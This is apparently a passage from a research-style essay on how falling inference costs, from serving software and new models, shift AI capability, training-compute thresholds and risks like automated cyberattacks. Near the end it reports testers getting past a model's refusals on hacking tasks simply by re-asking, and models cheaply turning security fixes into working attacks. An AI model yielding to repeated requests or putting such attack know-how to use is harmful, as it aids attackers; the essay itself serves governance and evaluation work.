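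The adjustment for chips is fairly small but uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, which means dividing by 1/0.7, or 1.43. The title of the source they cite refers to performance per dollar improving by 30 per cent, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and would raise the factor for GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5. Any single trend for chips is also a rough fit for inference, because decoding depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

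Correcting for chip prices would be much harder with data from 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and the cost of renting AI chips moved in opposite directions that year. Token prices were falling, so rents must have risen. Assuming that chips had kept getting 30 per cent cheaper would therefore underestimate the savings from software and new models.

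### How much weight can the threefold estimate bear?

The biggest weakness of the threefold estimate is its choice of models. With every open model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, more slowly than chips got cheaper. Adjusted for chip prices, the factor is 0.85, so the cost rose by about 18 per cent a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed, and don't try to get the best science score for the money. That is plausible, but it means the threefold figure applies to the leading edge of the market and not to open models in general.

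*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or researchers. The answer depends heavily on how fast inference becomes more efficient. In the paper's simulations, learning that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether such an acceleration happens.

Tadepalli treats the GPQA Diamond estimate of 3.2 as the closest available measure of this rate but notes that it comes from a small set of open models over a short period. The Pareto sample has 35 price records, covering about 20 months. The estimate also relies on computation inferred from prices, whereas researchers studying training efficiency can count operations directly.

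The paper therefore gives the estimate only half the weight in a combined figure of about 2.5 times a year. The other half comes from three studies of training efficiency (two on language models and one on image recognition), whose results range from 1.1 to 2.7 times a year. Adding them makes the result less dependent on one small data set, but it doesn't help to measure serving gains, because the studies concern the computation needed to train a model.

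Gundlach and colleagues give a very wide interval for GPQA Diamond, from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year. Over two years, a given score would become 2.4 times cheaper to reach at the low end and about 46 times cheaper at the high end. Even so, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from choosing one sample of models over another.

### New models or better serving?

The threefold figure, even if it is right, combines gains from serving software with gains from the models themselves. Gundlach and colleagues call what remains after their adjustments "algorithmic progress", which they define broadly enough to include model-side gains from better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Better batching and speculative decoding also lower the price of a token, so the figure includes their effects too.

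Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that distillation explains most of the threefold gain. Developers can use better large models to train better small ones, which then reach the old scores at a much lower price. Distillation would fit the rapid fall in the price of newly reached scores, because a developer can't distil an ability into a small model until a larger model has it. Many of the record-low prices in Epoch AI's data also belong to small models, such as Phi 4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

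But Gundlach and colleagues suggest that other changes to models, such as mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, may explain why prices fell fastest for high scores. Among open models, mixture-of-experts models offered many of the best combinations of price and score at medium and high cost, while ordinary designs remained the better value for the lowest scores. They warn against reading too much into this, since the mixture-of-experts models tended to be newer and may have had other improvements.

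Tadepalli adds a third possibility, overtraining, in which a developer trains a small model on far more data than would normally be worthwhile. The paper cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A regulator would therefore see a higher training total, whereas distillation can leave the small model's total low.

Price data can't show how much of the threefold gain came from each source. A new model's low price reflects its design, its training and the serving software of the day. Measuring the software's contribution requires following a single model over time.

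### The same model over time

Zhu found that the posted price of a given model fell by only about 10 per cent a year. Companies often don't pass on their savings, so this doesn't show that serving gains were very small. Gundlach and colleagues found just one case in their data of a company changing the price of a closed model after release. A developer can make an old model much cheaper to run, keep its price the same and use the savings to offer a low price on its next model. The improvement then appears in the price data as though it came from the new model.

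Prices of open models should be more informative, because hosts compete to run the same weights. In Epoch AI's data, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 cost $0.56 per million tokens in July 2023. By April 2024, a Llama 2 model of the same size cost $0.22, a 2.5-fold drop. If hosts switched to vLLM during those months, its two- to fourfold gain in throughput over earlier systems could account for the whole drop. But newer chips and a price war among hosts could also explain much of it.

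A better test holds both the model and the chip fixed. In the clearest example, SemiAnalysis's benchmarks showed that six weeks of software updates raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output on B200 chips to about 1.7 times its earlier level, at the same speed per user. Gains won't continue at that pace, which would reach about 100-fold in a year, because much of the early work is adapting the software to a new model, which engineers need to do only once. Output on AMD's chips rose even more in about a month, but only because their software barely worked at first.

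Gains on mature software are smaller. vLLM's developers reported up to 1.7 times more throughput from their new version in 2025, and the latest improvement to FlashAttention is only a few per cent. Speculative decoding adds a factor of perhaps 1.2 to 1.6 for a busy provider that hasn't yet adopted it. The main exception is a very large mixture-of-experts model running on dozens of linked chips, for which the SGLang team reported a fivefold gain over a simpler way of dividing the work.

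Together, these results suggest that a provider already using good software might gain a factor of 1.2 to 2 a year from serving methods. This is a rough judgement based on a handful of tests. None of them follows one model on one chip for a full year, and several come from the teams that wrote the software. A provider starting with poor software, or running a model that its software doesn't yet support well, could gain much more in its first year.

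If serving methods contributed a factor of 1.2 to the 3.2-fold annual gain, new models would have contributed the remaining factor of 2.7, but if serving methods contributed a factor of 2, new models would have contributed only 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, serving methods would account for between about a sixth and three-fifths of the gain. Byrnes could therefore be right that distillation explains most of the gain if the share from serving methods is at the low end of this range, but not if it is at the high end.

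Chip speed also limits the gains from serving methods. On the day covered by DeepSeek's published figures, each of its eight-chip servers generated 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, so at the usual two FLOP per parameter, each token takes 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Each chip was therefore doing about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly 14 per cent of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers.

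Perfect software could raise that output about sevenfold at most, or about 14-fold if the chip did all its arithmetic in 8 bits. The real limit is lower, because the rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. A 13-fold annual gain from serving software alone would nearly reach the 14-fold limit in one year. If prices keep falling at close to that rate, most of the fall will have to come from new models, better chips or lower margins.

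These studies use market prices from companies that serve many customers at once, so those prices barely reflect the much larger speed-ups available to someone running a model only for themselves.

### The best models cost more to run

The best available score has been getting more expensive, even as the price of any given score falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer record holders are often larger, and they write much longer chains of reasoning. If, for example, the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

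The direction of this trend is more certain than its speed, because the researchers' data include few record-holding models: seven for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests.

They also estimated how much of the progress in scores came from spending more on inference. For GPQA Diamond, scores in the Pareto sample rose by 1.30 logits a year, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to about 79 per cent in a year. When the researchers compared models with similar running costs, the rate fell to 0.68, which would raise the same score to only 66 per cent. About half of the progress was therefore associated with more expensive runs.

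The same adjustment made less difference on the other two tests, reducing the rate from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved models on those tests without directly making the models more expensive to run. Even on GPQA Diamond, accounting for cost didn't change the estimated rate when the sample was limited to the seven record holders.

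Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because the longer answers of reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell. This is compatible with a 13-fold annual fall in the price of a fixed score. Customers who kept using the cheapest model that could do last year's work would have saved a great deal, but many chose models that reason for longer.

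The cost of a record performance can fall quickly once other models catch up. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-effort version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If the price of that performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, it would be between $30 and $120 after two years. Improvements in serving methods alone, at a factor of 1.2 to 2 a year, would lower it only to between $750 and $2,100 over the same period.

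## When does cheaper inference make a model more capable?

An exact speed-up, such as speculative decoding, doesn't change the quality of a model's answers, so the model gets the same test scores sooner or for less money. The model can do harder tasks only if someone spends the saving on more inference for each task, by letting it reason for longer, make more attempts or take more steps as an agent, rather than keeping the saving as profit or using it to serve more customers.

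When the cost per token halves, a user with a fixed budget can buy twice as many tokens. How much the extra tokens raise the model's score varies a great deal from task to task.

### Longer reasoning

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that the user can adjust. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad set of tests and found that the cost per task rose from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at the maximum. The score rose with each increase in effort. If inference cost a quarter as much, someone who could previously afford only the lowest setting could use the highest.

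More reasoning at inference can raise a model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. The whole test also cost less at maximum effort, about $26,000 compared with $38,000 at low effort, probably because a model needs fewer moves to finish a game once it has worked out the rules. Scores didn't rise steadily with effort, though. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2 per cent, twice its score at low effort.

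In those runs, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. When ARC Prize used software that also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every effort setting, for $17,000 to $23,000. The software around a model can make it both much more capable and cheaper to run, without new training. An exact speed-up like speculative decoding can't add capability in this way, because it doesn't change what information is kept between moves.

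### More attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time would have an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt was right. A programmer can test each version of a program, but a patient who gets ten different diagnoses has no similar way to check them.

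*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how larger inference budgets affect six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit several answers in each run. The paper also compares one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

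| Test | Increase in tokens per run | Gain in score (points) | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
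| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests look small partly because evaluators already give models large token budgets on them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising a smaller budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent.

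On HealthBench, extra tokens in a single run added almost nothing, while ten separate runs added 28 points. Much of that gain would disappear in practice, because someone would have to pick out the good answer. The value of checking is clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts within a run added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they didn't.

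Newer models also gain less from starting a problem over. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

A developer that expects users to run a model many times on each problem can choose the model's size and amount of training text accordingly. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compare models given the same amount of inference compute. For example, 140 billion FLOP is enough for one token from a model with 70 billion parameters, or one token in each of 70 attempts by a model with 1 billion. They conclude that with many attempts, the best use of a given amount of training compute is a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A legal threshold based on training compute would treat this model the same as one trained at the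 usual ratio with the same compute. Their own models all had fewer than a billion parameters and did simple tasks, so applying the result to large models is an extrapolation.

### More steps for agents

An agent's token budget limits how long it can keep working. AISI measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14.

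Models can't complete some tasks on a small token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

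Each doubling of the budget in that study raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so a serving-side gain can be measured in doublings. Halving the cost per token is worth one doubling. Speculative decoding makes a busy provider's model 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, which is worth between a quarter and two-thirds of a doubling if the provider passes on the whole saving.

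But money wasn't much of an obstacle in these tests. Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. A criminal group could already afford that, so cheaper tokens would matter more to someone making thousands of attempts or working on much longer tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week.

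Faster inference can help a model do more even when the price stays the same. EAGLE-3 let one user get 2.4 times as many tokens per second from Llama 3.1 8B. At that speed, an agent with an hour to finish a job could take up to 2.4 times as many steps, but fewer if it spends part of the hour waiting for other programs.

### Toby Ord's argument

If extra inference makes a model more capable, a model trained below a legal threshold could perform like one trained above it. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He writes, for example, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. The first figure is a tenth of the European threshold, and the second is ten times California's.

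The figures come from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). An order of magnitude, or factor of ten, of extra inference counts as 0.7 orders of extra training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude is equivalent to increasing training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude, which would raise the model's effective training compute from 10^24 to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

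Multiplying inference by 10,000 would raise the cost of a one-cent answer to $100, which is very expensive for a product with millions of users. But Ord argues that a dangerous user may need only a few such answers, for instance to get information about chemical or biological weapons. Cheaper inference strengthens this argument, since a tenfold fall in cost would reduce the price of each answer to $10.

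Ord's main evidence that models can use this much inference is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation on the ARC-AGI puzzles as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, and some of o3's higher score must have come from its training. The comparison shows that a model can use a great deal of inference on a puzzle, but not how much a single model gains from doing so.

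Ord acknowledges that performance often reaches a plateau, after which more inference doesn't help. He also became more cautious over time. In February 2025 he thought inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of training thresholds. By October he wrote that it complicates them but doesn't necessarily mean abandoning them, because models with more training compute can benefit from extra inference too. (He makes a separate argument about using inference to train better models.)

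### How much training can inference replace?

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson studied this trade-off in 2023, before reasoning models existed. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, they looked at techniques such as repeated sampling and searching through possible moves in a game, and estimated how much extra inference could make up for less training:

| Type of task | Training saved (orders of magnitude) | Extra inference needed |
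|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Tasks that divide into steps or easier parts | about 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 |

Ord's rule of 0.7 is well within these rates. The disagreement is over how much training compute inference can replace. In Ord's example, four orders of magnitude more inference compute replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expect a trade that large only when a computer can check the answers with little compute, and even then they expect it to take at least five orders of magnitude more inference compute.

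Even that estimate is shaky, because it extrapolates results from AlphaCode, a program-writing system, over twice the range of the data. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its candidate programs, it took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. On a set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping even without a limit on submissions. *Train once deploy many*, a later Epoch AI analysis, similarly reports that the useful range of the trade-off is often a few orders of magnitude.

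However, Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking as a task whose results may be easy to check. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. AISI's results fit this, since success on its cybersecurity tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens. The strong form of Ord's argument is therefore most plausible for hacking, one of the abilities that regulators worry about most.

The range over which extra inference helps may also have grown since 2023. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, which lets them do tasks that no amount of inference would have allowed before. European and Californian law count the compute used for that reinforcement learning as training compute, so a developer that uses it to raise the level at which a model's performance plateaus also moves the model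 closer to the threshold.

### Checking the figure of 1.4

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument with newer data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He grouped public test results by the models' training compute and the number of tokens they used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. He wrote the analysis for a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international agreement based on training thresholds.

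Scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period he studied, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concluded that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

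The token counts don't match the figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. For a difference of 1.4 orders, the smaller models would have needed 25 times as many tokens, or about 2.8 million.

A token from a larger model also takes more computation, so counting tokens overstates how much extra inference the smaller model needs. Under the standard scaling laws that Roberts and colleagues use, the best model size grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so a model trained with ten times more compute would be 3.2 times as large. The smaller model would generate 14.4 times as many tokens but use only about 4.5 times as much computation, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more.

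Real models often differ less in size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. With that size difference, the smaller model would need about ten times as much computation, or one order of magnitude. The correct figure for this test is therefore probably between 0.66 and 1.16, depending on the models, which makes inference a better substitute for training than the post suggests.

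A single score on one test isn't enough to answer this question. The groups mix models of different designs and ages, and much of the training compute data is estimated. On a test of reasoning about long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found a gap of about one order of magnitude in tokens. He didn't study repeated attempts, which might make the trade more favourable where someone can check the answers.

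How much a model gains from using more tokens depends on the task. For the same proportional increase in tokens, the larger of the two gpt-oss models gained about five times as many points as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents. In general, the larger model benefited more on harder tests, so the gap between small and large models will be hardest to close on difficult work. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model, where the advantage of extra inference over extra training shrinks as the task gets harder.

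### Converting cheaper inference into training compute

If inference becomes s times cheaper, a user on a fixed budget can buy s times as much of it. If replacing one order of training takes r orders of inference, then

equivalent increase in training compute = s^(1/r)

At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate of 1.4, inference that is ten times cheaper is worth 10^(1/1.4), or about five times more training compute. Inference that is three times cheaper is worth about 2.2 times more. Other rates give quite different answers:

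| Orders of inference per order of training | Value of 3 times cheaper inference | Value of 10 times cheaper inference | Saving needed to match 10 times more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (GPQA Diamond, adjusted for model size) | 5.3 times | 33 times | 4.5 times |
| 1.16 (GPQA Diamond, tokens only) | 2.6 times | 7.3 times | 14 times |
| 1.4 (as stated) | 2.2 times | 5.2 times | 25 times |
| 2 (top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks) | 1.7 times | 3.2 times | 100 times |

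The last column is the gap between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Californian threshold of 10^26. At a rate of 1.4, tenfold cheaper inference closes about 70 per cent of that gap on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of about two. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then perform like one trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP did at the old prices. A model trained with between about 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would perform at least as well as one at the Californian threshold did, but the Californian law would not cover it.

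Larger models also get cheaper to run, so a small model doesn't overtake them. But a model trained with a given amount of compute can do more than before, so a training threshold that covered models with a certain ability when legislators chose it will later miss some models with that ability.

At a rate of 1.4, closing the gap would take a 25-fold saving on inference. Serving software alone would need almost five years to deliver that, even if it made inference twice as cheap every year, the top of the range suggested by tests of existing models. Chips also limit what software can save, and in DeepSeek's case they left room for at most a 7- to 14-fold gain. At the 1.4 rate, sevenfold cheaper inference is equivalent to about four times more training compute. At a rate of 0.66, a 4.5-fold saving would close the gap, and software could deliver it in a little over two years at the same pace.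 New chips and new models would add to the saving in either case.

All of these conversions assume that the model's score is still rising with more inference. On HealthBench, every model that McFadyen and colleagues tested had plateaued by 16,000 tokens, so making inference ten times cheaper would not substitute for any extra training compute. Models can also plateau at different points on the same test. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones. Cheaper inference also can't provide facts that the model never learned, and Villalobos and Atkinson exclude tasks that depend on specific knowledge from their estimate for most language tasks.

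Cheaper inference also doesn't make a model more capable for users who can already afford all the inference it can put to use. It only saves them money. A government agency or a large company may be in that position on many tasks, while a small group that has to stop its agents after a few million tokens would gain the most.

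## What else does cheaper inference make possible?

Cheaper inference can have large effects even when a model's individual answers get no better. The same chips can run more copies of the model or run each copy faster. More people can afford to use the model, and developers can generate more text and practice attempts for training new models.

### More copies or faster copies

Take a cluster of 1,000 chips that generates text as efficiently as DeepSeek's service did in 2025, at 1,850 tokens per second per chip. If each copy of the model writes 21 tokens per second, the cluster can run about 88,000 copies at once. (A copy here means one conversation or agent, and many of them share the same weights.) Now suppose that better serving software triples the cluster's output at that speed. Its owner can use the gain in different ways:

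| Use of the gain | Copies at once | Tokens per second for each | Time to write a million tokens | Million-token jobs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 88,000 | 21 | 13 hours | 160,000 |
| More copies | 264,000 | 21 | 13 hours | 480,000 |
| Faster copies, best case | 88,000 | 63 | 4.4 hours | 480,000 |
| Faster copies, at DeepSeek-R1's trade-off | 88,000 | 30 | 9.3 hours | 230,000 |

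The last row uses Patel and colleagues' estimate that DeepSeek-R1 costs about seven times as much per token when it answers 2.5 times as fast. With that trade-off, tripling capacity makes the same number of copies only 1.4 times as fast. Their estimates cover speeds of 50 to 125 tokens per second. At 21 tokens per second, extra speed probably adds less to the cost per token, so the true speedup should be between 1.4 and 3 times.

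Running more copies of a model helps with work that divides into separate pieces, such as checking a thousand programs for flaws, while running each copy faster helps when each step depends on the one before. A useful measure of capacity therefore has to count how many copies can run at a given speed. Artificial Analysis does this in its AA-AgentPerf benchmark, which replays the work of real coding agents and measures how many a system can run at once per megawatt, within set limits on speed and delay.

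New chips are also quickly increasing the number of copies that can run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Better serving software would add to this growth, and it works on chips that companies already own. The extra capacity is unlikely to sit idle, since demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

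Ord considers the number of copies of a new model that can run key to AI governance, because it determines how much the model can change on the day it is ready. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run "millions" of copies of it. If the model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. Making serving three times as efficient would raise that to 3 per cent.

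Ord also expects that the first AI systems to match people at a job may cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they spread. Suppose such a system costs ten times a human wage. If only serving methods improved, at the 1.2- to twofold yearly gain suggested earlier, its cost would take 3 to 13 years to fall to the human wage. If the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the price of a given test score, it would take 12 to 17 months. New models, cheaper chips and competition would account for most of that faster fall.

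### Which risks grow with the number of copies?

Automated cyberattacks are the clearest case, because an attacker can point each copy of a model at a different target or flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. At that price, $30,000 would buy about 30 attacks, or 90 if inference cost a third as much, provided there were enough suitable flaws.

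Speed also matters here because the model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, so an attack was useful only until the update arrived. If writing an attack takes four days and the update arrives in three, running a hundred copies in parallel at that speed won't help, but a copy that is twice as fast will finish in time. Fraud and targeted disinformation also grow with the number of copies, since each copy can write to a different person.

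Other dangers depend mainly on the quality of one answer, as in Ord's example of information about chemical or biological weapons. Once one copy of the model has given a correct answer, a thousand more copies add little, and the remaining obstacles are in the laboratory. Extra copies also can't help with a step that the model always fails.

A cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts, but each may achieve less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models in a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $10,000, an attacker could make about 118 runs with Opus 4.5 or 8,400 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network as even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't at the frontier when Anthropic released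 it seven months earlier. Thousands of V4-Pro runs would be more useful for finding weak networks than for breaking into this one.

The 70-fold price difference, which reflects different models and markups, is also far larger than any recent gain in serving efficiency. An attacker who wants many cheap attempts can therefore save more by switching models than by waiting for better software.

Defenders can run more copies of their models too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, suggest that companies with the most computing power could use more or faster copies to detect and counter attacks. If costs fall threefold for everyone, a company that could run a hundred times as many copies as its attacker still can. Whether that is enough depends on the type of attack. Pilz et al. point out that even a very capable model for predicting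 protein structures may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues' paper is mainly about training. As chips and training methods improve, a model with a given ability costs less to train. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. They describe two effects of this change. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that anyone with a fixed budget can train a better model than before.

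Together, these effects explain how an ability can spread while the leaders keep their advantage. The biggest spenders reach it first, then smaller companies, and eventually individuals. By then the biggest spenders have used the same improvements to move further ahead. The argument assumes that everyone spends a constant amount, benefits equally from new methods and can use only the models they train themselves.

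The access effect also applies to running costs, and is stronger in one respect because a user doesn't have to train anything. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate, a job that costs $1,000 in inference today would cost $100 to $200 a year from now. Serving methods alone would lower it to between $500 and $830. But the user still needs a model to run. Anyone can download an open model, while access to a closed one depends on the company's prices and on whether it accepts the customer.

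However efficient the chips are, they also need enough memory to hold the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. That would fill the memory of ten H100s, leaving no room for conversations. Batching lowers the cost per token for someone who already has those chips, but it doesn't help fit a model on one chip. Quantization can help a smaller model fit.

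Ord argues that if much of a model's ability comes from inference, stealing its weights becomes less attractive, because the thief still has to pay to run it. Open models become less useful to ordinary users for the same reason. Cheaper inference weakens both barriers, especially for someone who wants to run the model at scale, since a thief with only a few harmful questions could probably afford the answers already.

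The performance effect carries over less reliably, because extra inference helps only on tasks where the model's score is still rising. Suppose a model stops improving on a task after 10 million tokens, and one user can afford 2 million while another can afford 100 million. If inference becomes five times cheaper, the first user reaches the model's best performance and the second only saves money. Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern for training, where smaller developers catch up once the leaders reach a performance ceiling. Users of a single model can reach that ceiling much sooner.

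On tasks where scores keep rising, as they did in AISI's earlier cybersecurity study, a threefold saving would help rich and poor users about equally, so the richer ones would keep their lead.

The assumption that everyone benefits equally from new methods is also a poor fit for serving software, because large providers gain more from expert parallelism and people running a model just for themselves gain more from speculative decoding.

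### Frontier performance on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, with the best models available anywhere. On average, the models that fit on the card trailed by 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's combined index, by a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

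Serving methods contributed to this result mainly through quantization. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory. After setting aside room for the KV cache and other software, Epoch AI calculated that it could hold about 40 billion parameters at roughly 4 bits each. At 16 bits, the same space would hold only about 11 billion. Compressing the weights therefore allowed a model nearly four times as large. (Epoch AI assumed a text of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can write 20,000, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters at 4 bits.)

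Most of the improvement since then has come from new models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026. Over that period, the best open model it could run went from Llama 3 70B, which scores 10 on Artificial Analysis's index, to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scores 47. Quantizing many of the newer model's weights to about two bits helped it fit in memory, but no serving method could have raised the older model's score to 47.

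The lag still looked similar in spring 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort and Gemma 4 31B matched it at low effort, about eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Both open models can run on a MacBook after quantization. But they had less factual knowledge than GPT-5 and were more prone to making things up, scoring −42 and −45 on a test where GPT-5 scored −10. They also matched only GPT-5's lower effort settings, so they were further behind its best performance.

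In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this newer small model had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort and was only one point behind a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with more than 60 times as many parameters. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index. On the new set, which includes more long tasks for agents, the model scores 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). The change shows how much any estimate of the lag depends on the choice of tests. A lag of "about a year or less" is still a fair summary for short questions, but it is less certain for factual recall and long projects.

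Running such a model at home can also be slow. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up almost 15 gigabytes, and the RTX 5090 can read that much about 120 times a second. Qwen3.8 27B wrote 128 million tokens to complete the new set of tests, which would take the card 12 days at 120 tokens per second. A method that doubled the speed, as EAGLE-3 roughly did for a smaller Qwen model, would cut this to six days.

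People who can rent several large chips can use stronger open models. Epoch AI found that the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cybersecurity, the lag was 6 to 7 months in Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis and 4 to 7 months in AISI's tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

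Open models are also harder to control, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available and unrestricted within a year. Cheap inference makes open models easier to use, but this forecast still depends on companies continuing to release strong ones.

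### Using inference to train better models

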